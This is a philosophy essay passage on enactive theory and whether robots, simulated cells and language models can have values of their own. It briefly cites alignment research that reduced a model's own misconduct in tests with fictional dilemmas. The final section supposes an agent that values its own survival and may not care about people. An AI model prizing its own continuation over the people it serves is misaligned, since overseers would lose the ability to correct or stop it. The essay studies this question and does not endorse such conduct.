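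The closest parallel to the child and her ball is an agent's juggling record. The agent had celebrated a run of 50 catches, but when it checked the timings, it found that the cubes had never really left its grasp. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, though nobody else would have known or minded if it had kept the record. In its behaviour, at least, the agent both made the rules and followed them.

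The activity also worked as practice, although nobody had told the agents that a test would follow. Given an hour to put objects on the island's highest point, experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 and newcomers 3.5. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the island's designers did not know. Practice could also mislead them. One agent had wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note.

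A file in each agent's workspace described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file, but even without it, a model has still learned from human writing, which is full of games, records and the disappointment of losing them. The agents' words are therefore poor evidence of what they care about. When one agent accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a stone heart as a memorial. A person who did that would probably be sad, but a language model can produce a fitting tribute without being sad. Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything.

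Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, propose a stricter test of whether a goal is an agent's own. They discuss a group of robots that listen to one another's tunes and prefer those that are neither too familiar nor too strange. They ask why such a robot should be curious rather than hide in a dark room, and answer that its curiosity would have to be connected to its continued existence. The island agents fail this test because nothing they did could endanger them. But if every goal had to contribute to survival, the tenth bounce would fail too. The test is more reasonable if it requires the player to have something at stake, rather than requiring each game to help the player survive.

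One could judge how much a game matters to an agent, without relying on survival, by what the agent will give up to keep playing. A child called in to supper, for example, may beg for one more try. The island agents had no meals to miss and no other task competing for their time, so the experiment could not show how firmly they held to their goals. They also did not have to keep themselves playing, because a program told an agent to continue whenever it stopped. After finishing a model of a spiral galaxy, one agent wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and answered each of the next several messages with a single full stop.

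## Are such values still the designer's?

The agents on the simulated island invented their own games, but a company had trained the model behind them, and researchers had written the file that described them as curious. Every artificial agent has designers who choose its body, the limits it must stay within, the targets it should reach, or the score that determines which controllers are copied. According to the designer objection, the agent's values are therefore the designer's values, imposed indirectly.

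Giving the designer less to do doesn't easily avoid the objection. An engineer who uses rewards, formulas for internal reward or artificial evolution decides less about how a robot behaves but still decides what counts as doing well.

### Hunger, thirst and the edge of a table

The cognitive scientist Domenico Parisi described a robot whose controller has two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that these inputs help to produce the robot's behaviour, but they think that saying the robot wants a drink is at best a metaphor. The robot would have moved in the same way if Parisi had called the inputs "loneliness" and "boredom".

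Renaming the neurons behind an animal's thirst would not change the animal's behaviour either. They are neurons for thirst because they are connected with a shortage of water, which will kill the animal if it lasts. So Parisi's robot shows that a signal can be about a need only if the need exists apart from the signal. It does not show that a signal inside a machine can never be about a need.

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed a definition of cognition that does not require autopoiesis, or self-production. They call a system cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that satisfy a "viability constraint", a term they deliberately left vague so that it could also apply to things that are not alive. Their example is a robot that moves around on a table and must neither stand still nor fall off. The robot does not produce itself, so they conclude that a system can be cognitive without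 being autopoietic.

Froese and Ziemke reply by adding a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle. But crossing the middle makes no difference to the robot, only to the experimenter who made the rule.

The rule about the edge is less arbitrary, because a fall could smash the robot. Unlike a vase on the same table, which could also smash, the robot acts to prevent this. But turning back from the edge does not produce the robot's casing or hold it together. If the robot stopped in the middle of the table and never moved again, it would break Bourgine and Stewart's other rule but remain intact.

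The example is less decisive if the engineer programs the extra rule into the controller. The robot then turns back at the middle of the table as promptly as at the edge, so the rule affects its behaviour. Froese and Ziemke say that this changes nothing, since the constraint still matters only to the person who imposed it. Someone who thinks that a value is whatever steers an agent's behaviour will disagree. The example shows that a rule held only by an observer does not give the robot a value. It will persuade people that a built-in rule also fails to do so only if they already believe that something must be at stake for the robot.

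### An identity that the system makes for itself

Froese and Ziemke answer the designer objection by saying what a machine would need in order to escape it. Its goals are its own only if it generates its own identity and regulates its dealings with its surroundings so as to preserve that identity. They turn this into two design principles:

1. The system must be capable of generating its own identity at some level of description.
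2. The system must be able to regulate its sensorimotor interaction actively, in relation to a viability constraint.

The phrase "at some level of description" is there because observers can divide the same thing up in different ways. Someone who followed individual atoms through a bacterium would see a stream of matter, while someone who followed the membrane and the reactions inside it would see a network that keeps rebuilding itself.

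The second principle has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a designer or a fitness score may supply the constraint, and researchers can study regulation without asking where the constraint comes from. The robot that recovered from swapped sensors satisfies this reading. On the strong reading, the constraint must come from the identity that the system generates, so a machine has to satisfy the first principle before it can satisfy the second.

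Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. Engineers usually design an agent to behave well in its surroundings. Here they would have to design surroundings in which an agent forms itself and then behaves well. The two most popular methods in the field seem to be no help. If an engineer specifies the agent, it has not generated its own identity, and with artificial evolution somebody still has to outline the individuals to be selected.

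The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had noticed a similar contrast between watches and newts. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs first, then fits them together around a centre. A newt starts as a single cell and grows its organs outwards from there.

There is also a practical reason to attempt the hard problem. A machine that regulates its temperature does not maintain its own regulator, so if the sensor fails, the machine can no longer control its temperature. A cell, by contrast, rebuilds the parts that regulate it. Froese and Ziemke expect a machine organised this way to be much harder to break, which could interest engineers who do not care whether anything matters to the machine.

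### How existing machines measure up

Froese and Ziemke sort artificial systems by whether they must act to exist and by how they deal with their surroundings. Their first examples are expert systems (programs that draw conclusions from stored rules) and the mechanical "tortoises" that W. Grey Walter built in the early days of robotics.

| Dealings with surroundings | Exists whether or not it acts | Produces and maintains itself |
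|---|---|---|
| Hardly any | Expert systems | Bourgine and Stewart's model cell |
| Senses and moves | Walter's tortoises, Brooks's robots | Ikegami and Suzuki's moving cell |
| Also regulates how it senses and moves | Di Paolo's robot with swapped sensors | No artificial system as of 2009 |

A robot simulated by Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey belongs near the bottom of the middle column. It had to find food that lay either up or down a temperature gradient. It learned which way to go, and learned again when the food moved, although its connection strengths never changed. Its slowest neuron seems to have tracked which kind of surroundings the robot was in. Froese and Ziemke count this as a beginning of regulation, but artificial evolution had selected the robot for this ability. Di Paolo's robot, by contrast, coped with a change that evolution had not prepared it for.

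EcoBot-II is harder to classify. Chris Melhuish and colleagues designed this robot to get all its power from on-board microbes that turn unrefined biomass into electricity. Froese and Ziemke imagine it gathering enough biomass to keep itself foraging. It would be slightly more precarious than a robot that plugs itself into a wall, because its microbes can die. But it would not be producing itself, and Froese and Ziemke agree with its makers that it is a partnership between microbes and a machine.

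Froese and Ziemke then consider the same robot's foraging and its microbes together. The microbes would die without the foraging, and the foraging would stop without the microbes, so the two processes together might form an autonomous system even though the robot does not. They admit that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system in a pattern of activity like this, or even what counts as a single process once one sets the chemistry aside. This is a weakness in the first principle, because a builder who had satisfied it might have no way of knowing.

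The model cells in the right-hand column are clearer cases. Bourgine and Stewart's is a mathematical model of a hollow sphere with a membrane, which maintains itself as follows:

1. A raw material, A, passes through the membrane from outside.
2. Inside, pairs of A combine to make B. The components of the membrane, C, speed up this reaction.
3. Each C eventually decays into D, which drifts away and leaves a hole.
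4. When a B reaches a hole, it turns into C and mends it. If the hole is too big, the B may escape instead.

The membrane thus helps make the material that repairs it. The model cell does nothing else, but Froese and Ziemke compare it with *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives in surroundings that hardly change and has very little ability to act or adapt.

Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki started from a similar model on a flat grid and added three rules. Loose pieces could join the membrane, pieces at a right-angled corner could drop out, and linked pieces could shift into adjacent empty spaces without breaking the chain. The cell began to wander, and when there was more raw material in one direction, it moved that way, even though none of the rules was about approaching food. It did so because the membrane broke and mended more often on the side facing away from the material.

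Froese and Ziemke regard the moving cell as a minimal model of how a system's goals can be its own. The cell still can't regulate its movement. Round cells follow the gradient faster than spiky ones, and a cell is rounder when pieces drop out of its membrane more often. Froese and Ziemke suggest that the next step might be a cell that controls how often this happens.

### Designing the conditions

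The objector can say that Ikegami and Suzuki designed the cell's movement too, because they wrote the rules that produce it. The usual reply is that they designed only the conditions in which a cell could arise, not what would be good for it. We can test this reply by asking whether a designer could change what is good for a system without changing anything else about it.

A designer can change a thermostat's target by turning the dial, and can also reset the targets of an agent that learns from homeostatic reward. But Ikegami and Suzuki could not make raw material bad for their cell just by deciding that it was. They would have to rewrite the rules by which membranes form, which would produce a different kind of cell. Biologists who assembled a living cell would have even less control, because they could choose its ingredients but chemistry would determine what kept it alive.

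Defenders of artificial autonomy can also point out that organisms did not choose their origins, so an outside origin cannot disqualify a machine. Froese and Ziemke seem to agree, noting that the definition of autopoiesis identifies living things by the kind of system they are, not by how they behave or where they came from.

This does not fit well with their claim that enactive AI requires the designer to have "no direct influence at all". A chemist who assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule from a blueprint would have settled every detail, but from then on the bacterium would rebuild itself, need sugar and be able to starve like any other. If the kind of system determines whose values they are, the bacterium's values would be its own. The ban on direct design makes more sense as practical advice, since the parts of a living cell, unlike those of a watch, deteriorate while someone makes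 the rest.

So the designer objection fails in its simplest form, and enactive researchers can't use that form to dismiss a robot's values. They have to show that the robot lacks the right organisation.

### A death that someone can undo

Unlike the thermostat, the moving cell passes the test, but it exists only in a computer. Its death is a change in stored numbers, and a programmer can reload the earlier ones, so the objector may conclude that the cell never had anything to lose.

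The fact that an agent can be reset doesn't by itself show that nothing can be bad for it, since living things can also be paused and revived. Clinics freeze human embryos, which nearly stops their metabolism, and thaw them years later. Doctors restart stopped hearts, and nobody concludes that a revived patient was never in danger. Similarly, if biologists could copy a bacterium exactly, poison would still be bad for the original.

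The stronger half of the complaint is that nothing physical in the simulation keeps itself in existence. A bacterium that stops repairing itself disintegrates. When the simulated cell stops repairing itself, the computer's memory chips just store the numbers for a broken membrane instead of an intact one. The chips last equally well in both cases, and the computer goes on applying its rules to the scattered pieces.

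Enactive researchers disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing. Varela described his own simulations as a kind of proof of concept. Froese and Ziemke treat simulations as thought experiments whose consequences are too complicated to work out without a computer. So when they list a simulated cell among self-producing systems, they are classifying what it models. They also allow that agency may require particular materials and flows of energy as well as the right organisation.

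The dispute is over whether a simulated agent could really have a stake in its existence, as a simulated pocket calculator really adds, or would only simulate having one, as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Enactive theory gives some support to both views. It defines autonomy as a pattern of dependence among processes and does not specify the material, which suggests that a pattern in a computer might qualify. But it explains why anything matters to an organism by appealing to the physical fact that the organism will fall apart if it stops working. If that fact is essential, a simulation can help researchers understand values without having any.

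Some researchers in artificial life avoid this difficulty by trying to make self-producing systems out of real molecules. A successful system would be autonomous whether or not a simulated one could be. Calling it a machine or not would be mostly a choice of terminology.

### Organisms only, or anything that functions

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, denies that any algorithm can be an agent, even one that controls a robot. He argues that an organism manufactures itself and that its first goal, staying alive, comes with that activity, whereas an algorithm works on behalf of the people who supply its instructions, objectives and data. He adds that an organism's code and material are inseparable, while computers keep software as separate from hardware as possible. Organisms also live in a "large world", he argues, where they must work out which problems matter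 from scarce and misleading information. Algorithms are confined to a small world of well-defined data.

Language models now routinely deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, which Jaeger thought algorithms could not do. They infer what a vague request probably means and change their approach when the first attempt fails. If these abilities do not require self-manufacture, they cannot be evidence that algorithms lack agency.

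Jaeger's remaining claim is that an algorithm's goals are "always imposed from outside". This isn't enough to distinguish algorithms from organisms, since he accepts that natural selection often produces an organism's goal-directed behaviour. He also needs the point that organisms manufacture themselves. That rules out a program on an ordinary computer, but not everything people might build. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

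Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) are more cautious in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*. They argue that in the simplest organisms, moving around and building oneself are two aspects of a single organisation, because the same kinds of material transformation do both. As some organisms grew larger, they evolved a specialised system for sensing and moving. This system works separately from metabolism in some respects, but still depends on metabolism to build it. An ordinary robot has a counterpart to the specialised system but not to the metabolism.

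Moreno and Etxeberria then ask whether people could build an organisation like the natural one, and whether agency could rest on entirely different principles. Froese and Ziemke cite them as doubting that existing methods are enough, which leaves open whether machines could ever qualify. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno likewise includes a synthetic agent among the possibilities when he asks what the simplest agent would need.

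Many roboticists see no difference in kind between organisms and robots. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy*, trace part of the disagreement over this to two meanings of the word. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system can do without help, and robots can have more or less of it. Constitutive autonomy concerns whether a system produces its own identity, and people who use the word in this sense tend to see an absolute gap between organisms and machines. Both sides can therefore be right about autonomy, but the distinction does not settle which kind an agent needs to have values.

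Someone who thinks behaviour and function are enough for having values can argue that we already judge one another's values by behaviour. We conclude that a nurse cares about her patients from what she notices, what she gives up for them and what she refuses to do, without considering her metabolism. If a machine did the same as reliably, it would be odd to say that it lacked her values because it did not make its own parts. An enactive theorist can reply that we already know the nurse is alive, so our judgement takes her metabolism for granted.

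Those who think function is enough have to say how much of it is needed, or else the table robot will count as valuing the left half of the table. They might accept that it does, to a tiny degree. Anyone who thinks self-production is necessary has to explain why making one's own parts should have anything to do with caring for patients.

### Who judges, and by whose standard?

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria of success are its own or come from outside. They think reinforcement learning lets an agent evaluate its behaviour but does not make the criteria its own. This view is notable because Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

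They find some self-evaluation even in simple control systems, which continually compare the present state with a target. Reinforcement learning goes further because it takes delayed effects into account. A thermostat responds only to the current temperature, whereas a learning agent controlling the same boiler could learn to heat an empty kitchen at six because people come down for breakfast at seven.

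Rafiee and Sutton think that active inference and rewards for learning progress make the criteria less rigid, without making any existing system fully autonomous. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as candidates. The choice would greatly affect the agent's behaviour, since an agent that maintained its charge would look for sockets, while one that maintained its competence might keep practising until its battery ran out.

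Their questions apply equally to evolved robots and to agents with homeostatic rewards. The table also includes the kind of question Froese and Ziemke would ask, about what happens to the system when it does badly.

| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? | What happens if it does badly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, against the present setting | The householder | The room gets cold and the device stays intact |
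| Evolved light-seeking robot | Usually not, because the experimenter scores it after the trial | The experimenter's fitness score | It leaves fewer copies |
| Homeostatic learner | Yes, including delayed effects | The programmer's variables and targets | Its simulated stores run down |
| Language model | Partly, by checking its work | Human writing and the developer's training | It stays the same unless someone retrains or withdraws it |
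| Living cell | Yes, if it is adaptive | Its own organisation, on the enactive account | It falls apart |

The two original questions do not separate the cell from the homeostatic learner as cleanly as they seem to, because a critic can say that evolution set the cell's criteria from outside, just as the programmer set the learner's. The last column shows the difference that enactive theorists rely on. A cell that does badly loses the organisation that made sugar good for it, whereas the learner's targets stay where the programmer set them however badly it does.

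Rafiee and Sutton take a stricter view of language models than the one in the table. They argue that these models learn by imitating human text and cannot evaluate their own outputs without an outside signal. This fairly describes learning to predict the next word, but a current model can find and correct mistakes in its own argument. One of the island agents, for example, cancelled its juggling record after checking the timings. But its idea of what makes a record valid came from training, so the answer to the second question still favours the objector.

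### What developers train into language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, apply three enactive conditions for agency to language models. An agent must be an individual produced by its own activity, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

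The third verdict is the least secure now, because software around a model can keep it working on a project for hours without a person prompting each step. The first is much more secure. A language model doesn't build itself or wear itself out when it answers a question, and its connection strengths stay the same whether the answer was good or bad.

Developers also have considerable control over which values a model acquires. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about a specification of how a model should behave, before the usual training on examples of good conduct. Models given identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. This looks rather like turning the thermostat's dial, but it shows only where the models' values came from, which doesn't settle whose they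 are.

Trained-in values sometimes carry over to situations very different from the training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model whose honesty disappears when the setting changes hardly has honesty as a value. Even if a model were honest everywhere, its honesty would not help to keep it in existence in the way that enactive theorists require.

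A designer could try to give a model a stake by making it earn the money it needs to run. Suppose an agent sells translations, rents a server with the proceeds and stops running if the money runs out. Earning and running would then depend on each other, much as foraging and microbes would in EcoBot-II, and at some level of description the business might count as a system that maintains itself. But the agent would not have made the server or the model, and a stored copy of the model would survive the bankruptcy. The rent also differs from the decay of a membrane because the server's owner could waive it.

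## Is staying in existence enough to make anything good or bad?

Suppose an engineer built a machine that, unlike the translation agent, had to keep rebuilding itself or fall apart, as a cell does. Enactive theorists would accept that things could be good or bad for it. Their critics doubt that this follows, and the doubts apply to cells as much as to machines.

### From keeping going to caring

The reasoning, which comes from Jonas, goes from self-maintenance to concern and from concern to value:

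1. A system exists only as long as its own activity keeps it going.
2. Some events therefore help it to continue, and others bring its end closer.
3. Whether it continues matters to the system itself. (This is the doubtful step.)
4. So events that help it to continue are good for it, and events that bring its end closer are bad for it.

A biologist can check the first two steps in a laboratory, for instance by starving a cell and timing how long it lasts, but no such test would establish step 3. Jonas wrote that "we impute concern" to a thing that exists by constantly regenerating itself, and imputing is something people do.

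Without step 3, "good for" has only a weak meaning. Dry weather is good for a forest fire because it helps the fire spread, but nobody thinks the fire benefits. Enactive writers mean something stronger when they say sugar is good for a bacterium.

How much stronger depends on what "matters" means. If it means that the bacterium feels something, its precarious existence does not prove that it does. Froese and Ziemke concede that the link is not a logical necessity, and add that it leaves unsolved the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why there is anything it is like to be a conscious creature. But if "matters" means only that the bacterium's future depends on what happens to it, step 3 just repeats step 2, and sugar is good for the bacterium only in the sense that dry weather is good for the fire.

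Adaptivity offers a middle position. Unlike the fire, an adaptive cell detects when it is running short of what it needs and responds. That difference is real, but it concerns only how the cell responds, and a critic can still ask why responding to a shortage amounts to minding it.

In *Valuation*, a master's thesis on how valuing evolved, Krude (2025) uses an imaginary bacterium to separate what is good for a system from what the system values. The bacterium can digest only sucrose, which would keep it alive, but a defect makes it sense and pursue only trehalose, a similar sugar. It heads for trehalose wherever it starts and whatever gets in its way. Krude concludes that value has two aspects, one visible from outside and one that exists from the bacterium's own point of view. The distinction is useful, but pursuit is weak evidence of a point of view, since a homing torpedo also corrects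 its course towards a target from many starting positions.

### The appeal to being alive

Jonas supported step 3 by appealing to people's own experience of wanting to live. Froese and Ziemke find a similar argument in von Uexküll's work. People know from experience that they are more than mechanisms. They also perceive other animals as acting on purpose, which gives them grounds for thinking the same of those animals. They can then reasonably assume that an animal's sensing and moving make up a lived world for that animal.

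Di Paolo and colleagues ask readers to check the theory against their own experience, and to become skilled at examining that experience. Training changes experience, as when someone learns to taste wine. Practice might help people notice their own will to live, but it is hard to see how they could learn anything about bacteria from it.

People also readily see purposes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all of them described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or hid. Jonas also argued for extending concern to all life on the grounds that evolution connects every organism to us. But common ancestry does not show that other organisms share a particular trait of ours, since we are also related to organisms without eyes and do not conclude that they can see.

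Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, reject Jonas's inference as anthropomorphism, the projection of human traits onto other things. They point out that Jonas knew his project relied on an anthropomorphic assumption. Scientists normally don't accept unexplained purposes in nature, so they think enactive researchers must either drop the inference or describe a kind of science that could include it. They recommend returning to Humberto Maturana, whose version of autopoiesis can accommodate human experience without attributing concern to every living thing.

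*Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, one of several replies published alongside their article, objects that enactive researchers do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically. They do, but their biology mostly supports the first two steps, which Villalobos and Ward need not dispute. Another reply, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that the Maturanian alternative is open to the same charge. Even if that is right, neither side would have an argument for step 3.

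The appeal to experience is more persuasive for a dog than for a bacterium, because a dog's nervous system and reactions to injury resemble ours. The case for the dog therefore rests on much more than the fact that it keeps itself alive.

### Avoiding death and wanting something more

Even if a cell's continued existence matters to it, this may account for only part of what people mean by value. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett argues that a norm of staying alive is purely proscriptive, meaning that it rules out states that threaten to kill the system but gives no reason to prefer one safe state to another. For example, someone safe at home can listen to music or stare at a wall, and neither brings death closer.

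Weber and Varela described self-maintenance as self-affirmation. Barrett doubts that a system's precariousness shows that it values itself in this positive way. A system that repairs damage resists coming to an end, but this does not show that it affirms the life it is prolonging.

An enactive theorist could reply that value comes in degrees. In the earlier example of a cell that uses 1 unit of energy a minute, a store of 7 units lasts two minutes longer than a store of 5, so 7 is better even though the cell is in no immediate danger at either level. This explains why more stored energy is better, but it doesn't explain the value of music unless music always helps people live longer.

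Barrett also finds a limitation in Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, on which a system acts to get away from the limit of viability. Such a system never aims to improve itself, so if it is better off after recovering from a threat than it was before, that is luck. Barrett adds that on this definition, whatever a system does while it is safely within its limits may not count as behaviour, which would exclude much of what a well-fed cat does.

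Adding positive norms to the theory would be difficult, because if every cell had some ideal condition to aim at, the cell would not have set that standard itself, which conflicts with the enactive idea of autonomy. Barrett suggests that enactive theorists may have to stop defining value by persistence.

*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) makes the related criticism that enactive writers say systems generate their own values but treat conserving identity as a value every system has from the start. A system that is still forming also has no settled identity to conserve. For instance, a teenager cannot decide what sort of person to become by asking which choice would preserve the person she already is.

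It can even be unclear what has to persist. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, gives the example of crabgrass, which spreads across a field by runners, some alive and some decaying. There may be no fact about how many plants the field contains, and so none about whether a broken runner has injured one plant or killed another. Rafiee and Sutton's open question of what an artificial agent should maintain raises the same difficulty. Wiping an agent's memory would harm it if its competence has to persist, but not if only its hardware does.

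### Norms without concern

Other theories try to explain how things can go right or wrong for an organism without assuming that its survival matters to it. In Millikan's theory, the standard comes from what selection favoured in the past, so it can apply even to traits that usually fail. Hardly any sperm reach an egg, but that is still what they are for, because sperm exist today only thanks to the few that did.

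What natural selection favours may have little to do with what is good for the animal. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it and so passes to far more than half of a male carrier's offspring. Selection favours it for this effect. Yet mice that inherit two copies often die as embryos, and the males that survive are sterile. Selection history can explain what a piece of DNA or an organ is for, but a theory of what is good for the whole animal needs more than selection history.

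Bickhard, like the enactive writers, looks for norms in the way a system keeps itself going now. He distinguishes two kinds of stability, which an atom and a candle flame illustrate. An atom stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough, so it would last even if sealed off from everything else. A candle flame would go out, because it needs matter and energy to flow through it. The flame helps keep this flow going. Its heat vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. For Bickhard, whatever helps maintain the flame in this way serves a function for it.

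A candle that is running out of wax cannot change what it does to keep burning. A bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling as its situation changes, so it also maintains its ability to maintain itself. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance. It is similar to adaptivity, but he thinks adaptivity is hard to reconcile with autopoiesis, which a system either has or lacks. He also objects that enactive writers treat "precarious" as if it already implied a norm, without explaining where the norm comes from.

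His own explanation is that upkeep can have a function only in systems that need upkeep. This explains well why flames have functions and atoms do not. He also believes that David Hume's argument against deriving an "ought" from an "is" is unsound. But he has shown only that some processes help the flame last, so they are good for it only in the sense that dry weather is good for a forest fire.

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) take a different approach in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, starting from rules and mistakes. They borrow an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learning to add 2 gets every answer right until he reaches 1000, and then writes 1004. He says he is doing the same as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000", and so on. His interpretation fits every example he has seen. If following a rule meant following one's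 own interpretation of it, neither he nor anyone else could be wrong.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that if a bacterium's own response determines what sugar means to it, as in enactive sense-making, then no response can be wrong. They argue that norms require an agent that can make mistakes and realise it has made them, and that agents gain this awareness by learning a community's practices. Someone who has learned them can invent a card game and play it alone, as long as other people could in principle learn the rules. In *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), the same three writers had asked who could correct a cell.

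Sense-making does leave room for error, contrary to their claim. A bacterium that swims towards saccharin has made a mistake by the standard of its own metabolism, because saccharin does not feed it, however it responds. They are right that the bacterium cannot realise this, but that limits only which rules it can follow, not what can harm it. Lead in a newborn baby's milk is bad for her, though she has not learned any social practices either.

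Heras-Escribano and colleagues deny that norms are facts science could discover, so they could answer that "bad" expresses our own evaluation of the baby's situation. But that answer applies to evaluations in general, so it is no reason to treat the baby and the bacterium differently.

### A hurricane, an octopus and a hunger striker

These theories give different results for a process that maintains itself without being alive, an animal that dies for its young, and a person who values something above survival. Most female octopuses, for example, breed only once. The mother stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. For the human case, Krude imagines someone going on hunger strike for justice.

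| Theory | Flame or hurricane | Octopus guarding her eggs | Hunger striker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactive | Fuel seems to be good for it | Starving is bad for her | Starving is bad for her body but may serve another identity |
| Selection history | It has no functions because it has no ancestors | She is doing what selection favoured | Evolved abilities to learn and cooperate may have given her the goal, even if it kills her |
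| Bickhard | Whatever helps it to last has a function | Starving works against her self-maintenance | Starving works against her body, so her standard must arise at a higher level |
| Heras-Escribano and colleagues | It has no norms | She has dispositions but follows no norms | She follows norms that she learned from other people |
| Villalobos and Ward | It has no concern | Being alive does not show that she has any | Human experience gives direct evidence of her concern |

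A hurricane's winds increase evaporation from the sea, the vapour releases heat when it condenses, and the heat drives the winds. Each process needs the others to continue, so the enactive definition of value seems to imply that warm water is good for the hurricane. The usual reply is that hurricanes are not adaptive. A hurricane that stays in one place brings cold water to the surface, which weakens it, and it cannot respond by moving to warmer water.

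That explains why a hurricane does not make sense of its surroundings, but not why nothing is good for it. Di Paolo and colleagues hold that things can be good or bad even for a cell with no adaptivity, so they would need another reason to exclude the hurricane. They could require a system to produce its own components, since a hurricane does not make air or water. But this would also rule out habits and most of the other non-chemical identities that they want to leave open. Alternatively, they could make adaptivity a condition of value itself. Then nothing would be bad for a cell that could not respond to its falling energy store, but that is easier to accept than ruling out most non-chemical identities.

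The octopus, like the male honeybee that dies when it mates, is a problem for any theory that ties value to survival. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky reported removing the optic glands from female octopuses that were guarding eggs. They abandoned the eggs, began eating again and lived much longer, so the enactive view implies that the operation was good for them.

On the selection view, it broke something that was working. Suppose a female who stays with her eggs produces three young that live to breed, while one who leaves loses the whole brood and later produces only one that does. Genes for staying will then spread, even though they kill the mothers.

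An enactive theorist might look for a larger identity that the guarding helps to maintain. The mother and her eggs do not together form one, because the eggs depend on her but her own processes do not depend on them. Her line of descent is a better candidate. Kant counted reproduction as one way a tree produces itself, since trees come from trees, and octopuses likewise come from eggs that earlier octopuses guarded. But guarding would then be good for the line of descent and still bad for the mother, and the explanation would be very similar to Millikan's.

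It is simpler to accept that guarding her eggs is bad for the octopus. Selection shapes what an animal does, but its present organisation determines what harms it, so an animal can evolve to behave in ways that harm it. Wodinsky's operation could then have been good for the octopus even though it damaged a mechanism that was working properly.

This approach does not work for the hunger striker, because she knows that starving is bad for her body and thinks that something else matters more. Krude argues that justice must be a goal in its own right for her, because it conflicts with both her survival and her pleasure and so cannot be a means to either. Conflict alone does not prove this, because a means can also defeat the end it serves, as when a fever that helps fight an infection kills the patient. Better evidence is that she would continue the strike even if she learned that it did nothing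 for her health or happiness.

Krude follows the philosopher Kim Sterelny in tracing such goals to an ability to represent things without being prompted to respond in any particular way. A person can therefore think about justice when nothing around her calls for action, and can weigh it against staying alive. This ability explains how she can have the goal, but Krude admits he cannot say why it has positive value for her.

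Enactivists reply that people have social identities as well as living bodies. A woman who thinks of herself as someone who stands up to injustice would lose part of that identity if she gave in. This is convincing if she survives, but if resisting kills her, her social identity ends too. By the standard of persistence, giving in would have been better even for that identity, which might have recovered.

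The theorist could say instead that the strike is good for a political movement that will outlive the striker. But she might be acting alone, or expect the cause to fail. She wants the injustice to end, or at least wants no part in it, and neither aim is about keeping anything in existence. Her case therefore supports Barrett's suspicion that persistence is too narrow a basis for value.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues can more easily explain how she came to have a standard of justice and how she could be mistaken about what it requires. But her neighbours learned the same standard from the same community and still eat, so learning the standard does not explain why she is willing to die for it.

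### Good for a system and morally good

None of this makes a value morally good, any more than an infected wound is morally good because bacteria thrive in it. A goal also doesn't become good because someone puts it above her own life. People have willingly died for unjust causes, and Krude's description fits their sacrifices as well as it fits sacrifices for just ones.

Some enactive writers look for ethics in interactions between people instead of in survival. *Emotion and ethics*, which the philosopher Steve Torrance co-wrote, builds on participatory sense-making to explore the ethical side of emotional connection between people. This approach is more promising because moral questions often concern what people owe one another. But emotional connection cannot be the whole standard, since two bullies may connect emotionally while tormenting a third child.

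A theory of what is good for a creature can still contribute to ethics by identifying what would harm it, but a moral theory then has to explain why anyone else should care. Many people would say the creature's feelings give others a reason to care, and on that view the doubtful step matters a great deal. If a self-maintaining machine felt nothing, its need for energy might give people no more reason to help it than a hurricane's need for warm water does.

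## Would an agent that values its own survival care about people?

A self-maintaining machine that felt nothing might care as little about what happened to people as they might care about what happened to it. The more an agent's values come from its own needs, the less its makers can choose them. A thermostat has no needs of its own that could conflict with its owner's wishes. But the chemistry of Ikegami and Suzuki's simulated cell determined what the cell needed, so nobody could have made human welfare good for it just by deciding that it was.

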